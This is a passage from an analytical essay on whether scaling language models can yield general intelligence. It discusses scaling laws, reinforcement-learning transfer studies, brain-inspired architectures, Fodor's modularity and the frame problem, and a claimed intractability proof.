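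Human learners may do better partly because they choose their own experience. A toddler who wonders whether a cup will bounce can drop it, while a model in pre-training gets whatever text comes next. Evolution also prepares children to learn. Transformer mentions that babies only minutes old prefer blobs arranged like a face to other patterns. Defenders of language models often argue that a fair comparison would count hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of a person's training. Amodei, for instance, places pre-training somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime.

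The genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so recording even one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times the size of the genome. Anthony Zador made this argument in 2019 and called the limit a "genomic bottleneck". Evolution could have supplied a learning rule, a rough wiring plan and some drives, but not anything like a full set of trained weights. That makes it more like the engineers who design a network than like pre-training.

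The reply still has some force, because a good learning rule may be short to write down but extremely hard to find. The comparison also depends on the stage of learning. After pre-training, a language model can often pick up a new format or an invented word from two or three examples in its input, much as an adult can. If that ability extends to unfamiliar problems, developers need to train on trillions of words only once for all copies of a model. If it doesn't, the model will need new training data for each unfamiliar kind of work, and some kinds of work don't produce much.

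### A shared workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 as an account of consciousness. In his theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once without our awareness, and they compete for a workspace that holds very little information. The winner's information then goes to all the others. If you smell smoke while reading, the smell takes over the workspace, and the systems for memory, movement and speech can all use it. You remember the pan on the stove, get up and call out to whoever is in the kitchen.

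Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux connected the theory to long-range connections among the frontal and parietal regions of the cortex. When Dehaene and colleagues flashed words too briefly for people to notice, mostly visual and word-reading areas responded. When people did notice the words, activity spread to the parietal and frontal regions too. But a test on 256 people, which supporters of rival theories designed together and published in 2025, gave mixed results. The theory predicts a second burst of activity when an image disappears, but the researchers mostly didn't find one. They also found less detail about the images in the prefrontal cortex than the theory predicts.

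The broadcast is the part that matters for general intelligence, whether or not it has anything to do with consciousness. It lets a fact reach a specialist that nobody thought to consult, and integrative reasoning depends on this. In the example of the client who is divorcing, moving abroad and drawing a pension, the tax specialist would learn of the divorce without anyone first having to work out that it was relevant.

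A transformer already has something similar to a global workspace. At each position in the text, it keeps a running list of numbers that every layer can read and add to, and each position can draw on the others. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that agents built around language models come close to having a global workspace. But a standard transformer lacks the workspace's tight limit on what can enter. Its lists hold thousands of numbers each, and its parts don't have to compete for a few places.

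Some researchers have added such a bottleneck, called a workspace, to neural networks. In 2021 Anirudh Goyal and colleagues made the parts of a network compete to write to a small shared memory, which then broadcast its contents to all of them. This improved performance on several tasks. Benjamin Devillers and colleagues later used a workspace to link a vision network with a language network. Their system needed four to seven times fewer matched pairs of pictures and descriptions than training on matched pairs alone. Both experiments used small networks, so they suggest that a workspace is useful but don't show that a large model needs one.

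*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to join specialists, which is to replace one giant model with many small ones, each trained on a single field, and a general model that coordinates them. Given a question about a new drug, the coordinator would split it up, send the parts to a legal model and a biochemistry model, and combine the answers. Belova and colleagues expect this to save a great deal of energy, because only the relevant models would run. But a specialist can contribute only if the coordinator identifies it as relevant. A workspace avoids that problem by sending everything to every specialist, though this means keeping them all running.

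### A controlled test of a brain-inspired design

Researchers rarely test a brain-inspired design by removing the brain-like part and keeping everything else the same. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on Chollet's ARC puzzles, did this with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

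The Singapore company Sapient released HRM in June 2025 and modelled it on the brain's use of different levels and timescales. It has a slow module for planning and a fast module for details, and the two take turns updating a shared internal state. After each round, HRM produces an answer and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, an outer loop sends the work through the network again. Sapient reported that HRM, which has only 27 million weights, scored 41 percent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first ARC test. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed a score of 32 percent on hidden puzzles, which it called impressive for such a small model, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

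The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although they hadn't tuned it for the task. With only one pass through the outer loop, the two designs did equally well. HRM was slightly better with more passes, but it also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using more passes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with a single pass.

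HRM was also less general than one might infer from its score. It was trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent, so most of the performance came from training on the test puzzles' examples. When it answers, HRM uses a code to identify the puzzle instead of using the examples, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data.

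A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which dropped the two modules and the biological reasoning behind them. Its single network, with two layers and 7 million weights, repeatedly revises its own answer. She reported 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, both higher than HRM's scores. But the model has HRM's other limitations. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting among 1,000 attempts accounted for 10.75 points of its score, and that it solved nothing when the puzzle's code was blank or wrong.

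*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also treats the separate modules as unimportant. It describes HRM as making successive guesses, and reports that more varied training examples and more guesses raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5 to 96.9 percent.

These results count against HRM's two-module layout, but they are more favourable to another brain-like feature, feedback. The outer loop carries information from the end of the network back to its beginning, which is feedback in the strict sense needed to test the necessity claim. Adding feedback doesn't require giving up the transformer, since an ordinary transformer also benefited from the outer loop, and engineers had already built transformers with such loops in 2018. The tests don't show that feedback is necessary, because they compared small networks on one family of puzzles. A larger network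 might get the same benefit from more layers or from writing out its intermediate steps.

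## How scale and training could produce generality

Supporters of the scaling view expect a language model to learn most of these functions through training, without engineers building a part for each one. Training to predict varied text should reward a network for learning things that are useful in many subjects, and a larger network with more data should learn more of them. The model can then learn new tasks from examples in its input, and reinforcement learning can train it to reason for longer.

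### Skills learned from predicting text

A model has to add to predict the total on an invoice, and adding also helps it predict a restaurant bill or a league table. A network could learn to add separately for each kind of document, but every extra copy would use weights that could have reduced errors elsewhere. Training therefore tends to favour one skill that serves many kinds of text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found an example in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The patterns of activity it used to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also appeared when it worked out a journal's year of publication from the volume number.

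A trained model can also learn a task from its input while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If the input pairs "gelp" with "pleg" and "tarn" with "nrat", a good model will pair "mips" with "spim" without being told to reverse the letters. OpenAI demonstrated this in 2020 with GPT-3, which got 34 percent of three-digit additions right when given only the question and 80 percent when also given solved examples.

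Predicting text can produce this ability because many documents set up a pattern and continue it. A novel may introduce an invented surname on page one and use it for 300 pages. A model makes fewer errors if it can look back to the last time the current word appeared and predict whatever followed it then. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues found parts of transformers that do this. These parts formed early in training, just as the models abruptly got better at using earlier text.

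In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues tested whether more varied training makes in-context learning more general. They gave small transformers lists of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden formula, which changed from list to list. A transformer trained on only a few formulas treated every new list as if it followed one of them, but one trained on enough formulas could work out unfamiliar ones about as well as a standard statistical method. This is good evidence that varied training can turn a set of memorised tasks into a general method, though the formulas were all of one simple type.

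### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers choose E, A, B, α and β to fit the measured losses.

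The formula led Hoffmann and colleagues to build Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With corrected values for the five constants, the prediction for Chinchilla is

1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

A model that gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent every time would have a loss of 1.97. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. It used roughly as much computation as Chinchilla, and the same formula gives it a loss of 2.00.

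*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) derived the corrected constants from 245 of the original data points, which it recovered from a published chart. The original constants fitted those points poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because the original paper had rounded the results. They also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues tried. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results also hold despite errors of up to 15.2 percent in the reported model sizes.

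That ratio minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget. However, developers often train a small model for much longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, for example, was trained on more than 2,500 tokens per weight.

The formula predicts a model's loss but not how general its abilities will be. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, which was more than 7 points better than Gopher. The formula can't be used to predict that gain from a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.97, or to predict how much the fall helps with work nobody has prepared the model for. The returns also diminish, since giving Chinchilla ten times the weights and ten times the data would take 100 times the computation and reduce its predicted loss only to 1.89. That could still improve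 its abilities a lot if the remaining errors were mostly in passages that require difficult reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, such as a maths problem with a known answer. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times. Suppose it makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the right attempts, which scored above the average, more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

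If checking a result or trying a second approach leads to more right answers, reinforcement learning makes those habits more common, without anyone having to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model that it had not first trained to imitate worked solutions. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and its answers became much longer.

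Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes the model sometimes achieves, so its result depends on pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, then on written reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The loss after pre-training was a good predictor of how well a model solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Lower loss can therefore lead to better reasoning, at least when pre-training and reinforcement learning are about the same game.

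### Does reasoning training transfer?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning on maths also improves other skills. If it improved only maths, developers would have to train a model separately for every kind of work. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating a larger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the score on a coding test from 29.7 to 40.6 percent, while imitation lowered it to 21.9. On a test of following instructions, reinforcement learning barely changed the score, from 69.2 to 70.0 percent, while imitation cut it to 42.3.

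A later experiment, reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. The researchers trained the same base model on maths problems from the same collection. Its coding score improved again, from 29.4 to 35.3 percent, but its score for following instructions fell from 66.2 to 59.6 percent and its score for using tools fell from 30.9 to 22.7 percent. When they gave the same training to Gemma 3, a Google model, several results went the other way. Gemma's score for using tools rose by 9.3 points, and its planning score fell by 4.3 points, whereas Qwen's planning score had risen by 11.8.

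Huan and colleagues reported that Qwen's planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent after training, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured the same model at 54.3 percent on that test before training. Much of the rise may therefore reflect how the researchers prompted the model or marked its answers.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The table shows how many percentage points it gained in each domain.

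| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Any of the four kinds of training improved maths, but logic and puzzles improved much more when the model was trained on them directly. Some of the science gains are suspect. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, yet the model started at about 10 percent and reached only 19.6 percent after maths training. Part of the gain probably came from learning to give answers in the required form.

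Yang and colleagues suspect that maths improved so easily because the model had already seen a lot of it in pre-training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found the same pattern across six domains and two model sizes. Maths, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, benefited from training in other domains, while logic, simulating programs and reading tables mostly didn't.

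Training a model on conversation can improve its maths. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on maths raised a model's score on 500 maths problems from 71.6 to 79.8 percent. Training on open-ended chat requests, with a second network scoring replies by how much people would probably like them, raised it to 79.2 percent. Better formatting explained little of this gain, since only 1.8 percent of the original answers had been correct but badly formatted. The chat training can't have taught the model much new maths, so it more likely made the model better at using what it had learned in pre-training. Maths training, by contrast, improved conversation far less than chat training did.

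*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most negative results. The researchers compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. The researchers then trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on maths improved coding and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine.

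Differences in strategy may explain why the results vary so much. Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions and found that Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before maths training and 2.66 afterwards. Training seems to strengthen strategies that work on the training problems, which helps with another task only if the same strategies work there. Training can also make a model more accurate but less versatile. On AIME 2024, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt doubled to 33 percent, but the number of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 of 30 to 25. On a planning puzzle that it had rarely solved before, both measures improved.

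More varied training may reduce this problem. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned a strategy good enough for their training tasks but not for harder versions with unfamiliar functions. Adding a related task to the training made the strategy more general. Variety may matter more than the training method. In *X-Reasoner* (2025), imitating solutions from many fields worked slightly better overall than reinforcement learning on maths alone. The experiments show that transfer occurs but is uneven, and is strongest where pre-training has already taught much of what the task requires. They used fairly small models and a few domains, so they don't show how much transfer developers get from the far larger and more varied training of leading models.

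### The bitter lesson and Sutton's doubts

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton drew his evidence from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, the methods that eventually worked best relied on search or learning, which he thought could keep improving as computation became cheaper. He concluded that engineers should build systems that can make discoveries themselves, rather than building in what people have already discovered.

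Sutton nevertheless doubts that language models are the right way to apply this lesson. His position is more consistent than R&D World suggests when it reports that he has publicly praised Marcus's criticism of these models and calls this a change of course. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models use a great deal of computation but also depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge in text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly meets this aim, since the model learns from the results of its own attempts, but people still choose the tasks and the learning normally stops before the model is used.

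### Coverage of the training data

A model that has read almost everything may look general only because very little is new to it. In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that scale produces "broader narrow intelligence", which covers more tasks without adapting to new ones. Kriuk points out that a transformer keeps the same architecture even when a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, would solve the problem better. Belova and colleagues argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as maths and coding, which already have precise rules and concepts for them to learn.

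Kriuk's example is weak, because a language model can write and run a program that builds a decision tree, and people don't rewire their brains into decision trees either. The broader objection is harder to answer. In-context learning shows that models can do more than repeat their training data, and Raventós and colleagues showed that training on varied tasks can produce a method that works beyond those tasks. But the transfer experiments fit the objection quite well, since the domains that benefited most were the ones the models had probably seen most often. Only tests on tasks unlike anything in the training data can distinguish generality from very wide coverage.

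### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that small models lacked and that seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. If they were right, an ability missing from today's models might appear in the next without warning. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit number right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole number right is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.99, that chance rises from 0.1 percent to 11 percent to 90 percent. A test that counts only perfect answers could make this improvement look sudden, whereas marking each digit separately would show that it was steady. More than 92 percent of the sudden abilities that Schaeffer's team examined in one large collection of tests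 appeared under two scoring methods that gave no credit for a nearly right answer.

The way tests are scored may not explain every jump in performance. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models did no better than guessing on some tests until their loss fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses two other complications. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse at a task. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones.

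The scaling view doesn't depend on abilities improving in sudden jumps. Steady improvement would make progress easier to forecast, and a jump in a score that gives no partial credit can still matter to someone who needs the whole answer to be right. But if most abilities improve gradually, supporters can't assume that an ability that shows no sign of improving will suddenly appear in a larger model.

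### Sutskever, Marcus and the case for new ideas

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work helped to show the power of scale, now thinks that scale isn't enough. Transformer quotes him saying that AI has gone "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He made this argument in a 2025 interview with Patel, where he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and another who practises for only 100 and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers train them intensively on problems like those in the tests.

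A supporter of scaling can reply that developers pay for the 10,000 hours only once, as with pre-training. That answers the complaint about cost, but not the one about generalising.

Marcus goes further and calls for different architectures. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which eventually slowed. He argued that the mind has parts that work in different ways, whereas a language model relies on one method, predicting sequences. He therefore favours modular systems and hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is betting instead on a single model for almost everything.

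Training can make different parts of a transformer do different jobs, so a uniform design doesn't have to produce uniform behaviour. Marcus is right that a past trend doesn't guarantee future progress, but the disappointing models he cites, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, are weak evidence of a general limit. The publication Transformer surveyed the sceptics and found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working.

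In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus also quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying "I bet there is another new architecture to find", with a gain as big as the transformer's over the LSTM, an older network that read text one word at a time. Architecture does affect what scale can achieve. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words. However, Altman was predicting a large improvement, which doesn't mean that transformers would fail to become general without it, or that the next architecture has to be more like a brain.

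### Scale or new design?

Today's leading systems combine a transformer with reasoning training, tools and stored notes, so both sides can claim credit for their success. Reasoning training fits easily with the scaling view because it adds computation and varied practice without changing the architecture. Tools are harder to classify. Marcus has argued that a language model that writes and runs programs is already a hybrid of networks and symbols, since engineers designed the programming language by hand. Supporters of scaling can answer that the model learned to use the language through ordinary training, much as a person learns to use a calculator.

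One way to judge how much of a system's generality comes from training is to look at how much of the solution engineers supplied. A model that learns for itself when to use a computer or a notebook, which are useful for almost any task, still gets most of its generality from training. If engineers write separate procedures for breaking down legal and medical questions, they supply some of the generality themselves. A network that changed its own weights as it worked, or sent signals from later layers back to earlier ones, would be a new architecture, even if developers then improved it by scaling it up.

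### What would count against the scaling view

The view that scale and training could produce generality can't be tested if its supporters can credit every success to scale and blame every failure on too little of it. To make it testable, they would have to fix the architecture in advance, say how much they will increase the training, and let someone else choose a hidden set of unfamiliar tasks.

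Suppose developers then increased the computation tenfold, and tenfold again, while widening the training from 10 kinds of work to 100 and then to 1,000. The scaling view predicts that scores on the hidden tasks would also rise. If the loss kept falling and the trained skills kept improving, but scores on the hidden tasks stayed flat and well below people's, the extra training would have increased only the model's coverage. That would be strong evidence against the scaling view for that architecture, especially if a different architecture kept improving on the hidden tasks with the same data and computation. If progress stopped because developers ran out of data, money or electricity, the scaling view could still be true in principle, but it would no longer offer a practical way to build a general machine.

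## Why reasoning across domains might resist automation

Unfamiliar tasks are hardest to prepare for when nobody can say in advance what knowledge they will need. Philosophers described this problem long before there were language models, and the main theoretical argument for the difficulty claim depends on it:

1. A specialised task comes with a fixed description of its inputs, its goal and what counts as success, so engineers can decide beforehand which facts the machine needs.
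2. Integrative reasoning has no such description, so the machine must work out for itself what is relevant.
3. Working out what is relevant, when anything the machine knows might be, is harder to automate than any task for which engineers have already settled the matter.
4. Therefore, integrative reasoning is harder to automate than specialised tasks.

Premise 1 is too simple, because a task can have a fixed standard of success and still leave open which ideas are relevant. Fermat's last theorem is about powers of whole numbers, but Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with elliptic curves, which don't appear in the theorem. So some specialised work already requires people to find relevant ideas in unexpected places. Premise 3 is more controversial, and most of the debate is about whether it is true.

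### Fodor on perception and belief

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor distinguished the mind's input systems, such as vision, from its central systems, which form beliefs and make plans. He thought the input systems were modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that he attributed to modules, including speed and a fixed neural architecture. The most relevant here is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can't use most of the information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them.

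Fodor thought belief formation was different in two ways. It is isotropic, meaning that anything you know may bear on anything else. It is also Quinean (after the philosopher W. V. Quine), meaning that you judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else you believe.

Suppose you come home from holiday and find a puddle on the kitchen floor. Last night's frost, your upstairs neighbour's new bath or a friend's remark that your make of dishwasher leaks might help you explain it. Your reasoning is isotropic, because anything you know could turn out to be relevant. A burst pipe would explain the water, but you remember turning off the supply before you left. To accept that explanation, you would have to doubt your memory or suppose that someone with a key had turned the water back on. Your reasoning is also Quinean, because you are weighing whole sets of beliefs against one another.

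Fodor thought that cognitive science could explain modules but had made almost no progress on central systems, and perhaps never would. He understood computation as manipulating symbols according to their local form, whereas the importance of a belief depends on the whole set of beliefs it belongs to. If he was right, engineers could automate perception one module at a time, but the same approach would fail for general reasoning, because a system that routes tasks between specialist programs would still lack a central system.

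### The frame problem

Engineers had already met a narrower version of this difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a program's only rules are that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If someone paints a box blue and then moves it, the program can't conclude that the box is still blue, because neither rule establishes that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Engineers could add a statement for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, they would need almost 100,000 statements.

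A better solution is a default rule that things stay the same unless there is evidence that they have changed. Standard logic can't express this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added, so researchers developed logics that could. The early ones sometimes gave absurd results. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. Under one such logic, the gun might have unloaded itself during the wait, leaving the man alive. Either the man or the gun had to change unexpectedly, and the logic had no rule for choosing between them. Researchers later fixed such errors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical problem as more or less solved.

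Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for the broader question of what to reconsider when something changes. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the cup's location changes but the room's temperature doesn't. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that updates only the facts directly involved in its goal will lose track of the spoon, while one that reconsiders everything it knows will never finish. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' versions only superficially related to the original, and Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's the "loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all". They may be right about the name, but a robot in a real kitchen would still have to decide what to reconsider.

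Checking everything becomes impractical as the number of facts grows, because facts can matter in combination. A robot that stores 20 facts can check each one separately in 20 steps, but any subset of them might be the one that matters, and there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets. A computer that checked a billion subsets a second would finish in about a millisecond. With 60 facts it would need more than 36 years, and with 100 facts about 40 trillion years.

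This rules out exhaustive checking, but not every other method. Exhaustive search is also impossible in Go, yet AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 by learning which moves were worth examining. The robot's main obstacle is recognising what is relevant, not the size of its memory. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

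McDermott replied that people overlook things too, so a machine need not be perfect. Fodor answered that a machine which considers only some of its knowledge still needs a way to decide which part. Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory suggests one. In their theory, a fact is more relevant when it leads to more useful conclusions and takes less effort to process. A mind could therefore start with the facts it recalls most easily and stop when further thought no longer seems worthwhile. This works only if it tends to recall useful facts first, which a machine might be able to learn to do.

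### Dreyfus and background understanding

Dreyfus doubted that engineers could write rules for deciding which facts are relevant. Suppose a robot moves a cup from a cupboard shelf to within reach of the teapot. The cup's new position matters if the robot is making tea, while the clear shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. Engineers could list the relevant facts for each job, but the robot would then have to recognise which job it was doing. To do that, it would have to pick out the relevant features of the situation, and which features were relevant would depend on a wider context that it would also have to recognise. Dreyfus concluded that the engineers faced an infinite regress.

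He thought people avoid the regress because they never start from a list of neutral facts. Someone making tea is already familiar with kitchens, and this familiarity consists largely of skills and habits, not stored sentences. But he didn't explain how it helps when a problem connects fields that nobody has connected before. In 2005, Murray Shanahan and Baars proposed that specialised processes judge relevance in parallel and a global workspace combines their contributions.

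The regress is a strong objection to hand-written rules, but a neural network can learn from examples instead. In 1988, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that any set of examples can be extended in many ways, and that a network would extend it as people do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. They added that the network might even need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections. If so, their argument for the difficulty claim would become an argument for the necessity claim.

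Language models are evidence against this prediction. They have no human body, and their architecture is not the brain's, yet they usually extend examples in ways that people find sensible. A defender of the Dreyfus brothers could reply that the models learned a sense of relevance from text written by people with bodies and needs. That may be true, but it would mean a machine can acquire much of this sense without being built like a person.

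### Do language models solve the problem?

A transformer estimates relevance with a calculation called attention. Each position i in the text produces a list of numbers qᵢ, its query, and each position j produces another list kⱼ, its key. The weight that position i gives to position j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum covers every position that i can draw on. Suppose that a model is working on a pension question and the values of q · k / √d for earlier mentions of a divorce, a holiday and a lunch are 3, 1 and 0. If there were no other positions, the weights would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent, so the model would draw mostly on the divorce. Training sets the weights that produce the queries and keys, so nobody has to write a rule saying that divorces affect pensions.

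In a 1,000-token text where each position can draw on itself and earlier ones, attention takes 500,500 comparisons for each set of queries and keys, far fewer than the 2^1000 subsets of those tokens. Later layers can combine what earlier layers have gathered, so a model can respond to facts that matter only together without listing every combination. Its general knowledge is in the weights that process each token, so it doesn't search a list of that knowledge either.

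Language models avoid the technical frame problem, since they don't keep a database of sentences to update by logical rules. They have also solved much of the practical problem of working out which facts are relevant. In Dreyfus's horse-racing example, a current model that reads about the horse's allergy and about goldenrod growing beside the track can infer that the goldenrod affects the bet.

Whether trained networks have solved Fodor's problem depends on what counts as a solution. Fodor wanted an explanation of how minds find what is relevant, and we mostly can't read one from a network's weights. But the claim at issue is that general intelligence is harder to automate, and a machine can do a job that nobody can fully explain. A more serious worry is that writers usually put related facts near each other, so models may have learned which things people already connect. Their success with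 familiar connections is therefore weak evidence that they can find connections nobody has made.

Attention can also give weight to the wrong things. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In a problem about counting kiwis, they added that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Accuracy fell by about 65 percent for the worst-affected model and by less than 20 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

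The opposite mistake is to miss something relevant. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. In one example, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of the questions correctly when the text was short, but only 69.7 percent when it was 32,000 tokens long. Newer models have replaced those tested in both experiments, so the results illustrate how attention can fail but don't show how often it fails now.

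Facts that are in neither the weights nor the input are a further problem, because the model has to decide to look for them. Suppose an agent changes the name of a product in a company's software. It can search for the old name and run the tests, which will catch most mistakes in the code. But the name may also appear in a contract that requires the company to notify a customer of any change. The agent could easily find the contract if it decided to look. This form of the frame problem applies to the whole system of model, harness and stored documents, and a longer input only partly helps.

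### A claimed proof of intractability

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that no practical amount of training could produce human-like reasoning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so at least one suitable algorithm exists. Dr. Ingenia only has to find a program of limited length that matches human behaviour slightly better than chance.

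Let n be the number of bits needed to describe a situation s, let B be the set of possible behaviours, and let B_s be those that a person might show in s. Dr. Ingenia's algorithm A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can be small, but it mustn't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If two of eight behaviours are human-like in every situation, a random choice will be human-like 25 percent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, Dr. Ingenia would need only 26 percent. The learning method also doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

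The proof is by contradiction:

1. Take a set of examples with yes/no labels, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding out which is the case is intractable.
2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always met the standard above.
3. Anyone could run that method on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones.
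4. If the best program did noticeably better than chance, the labels would be perfectly predictable. Otherwise, they would not be.
5. This would be a fast solution to Hirahara's problem, which is impossible if that problem is intractable. So Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

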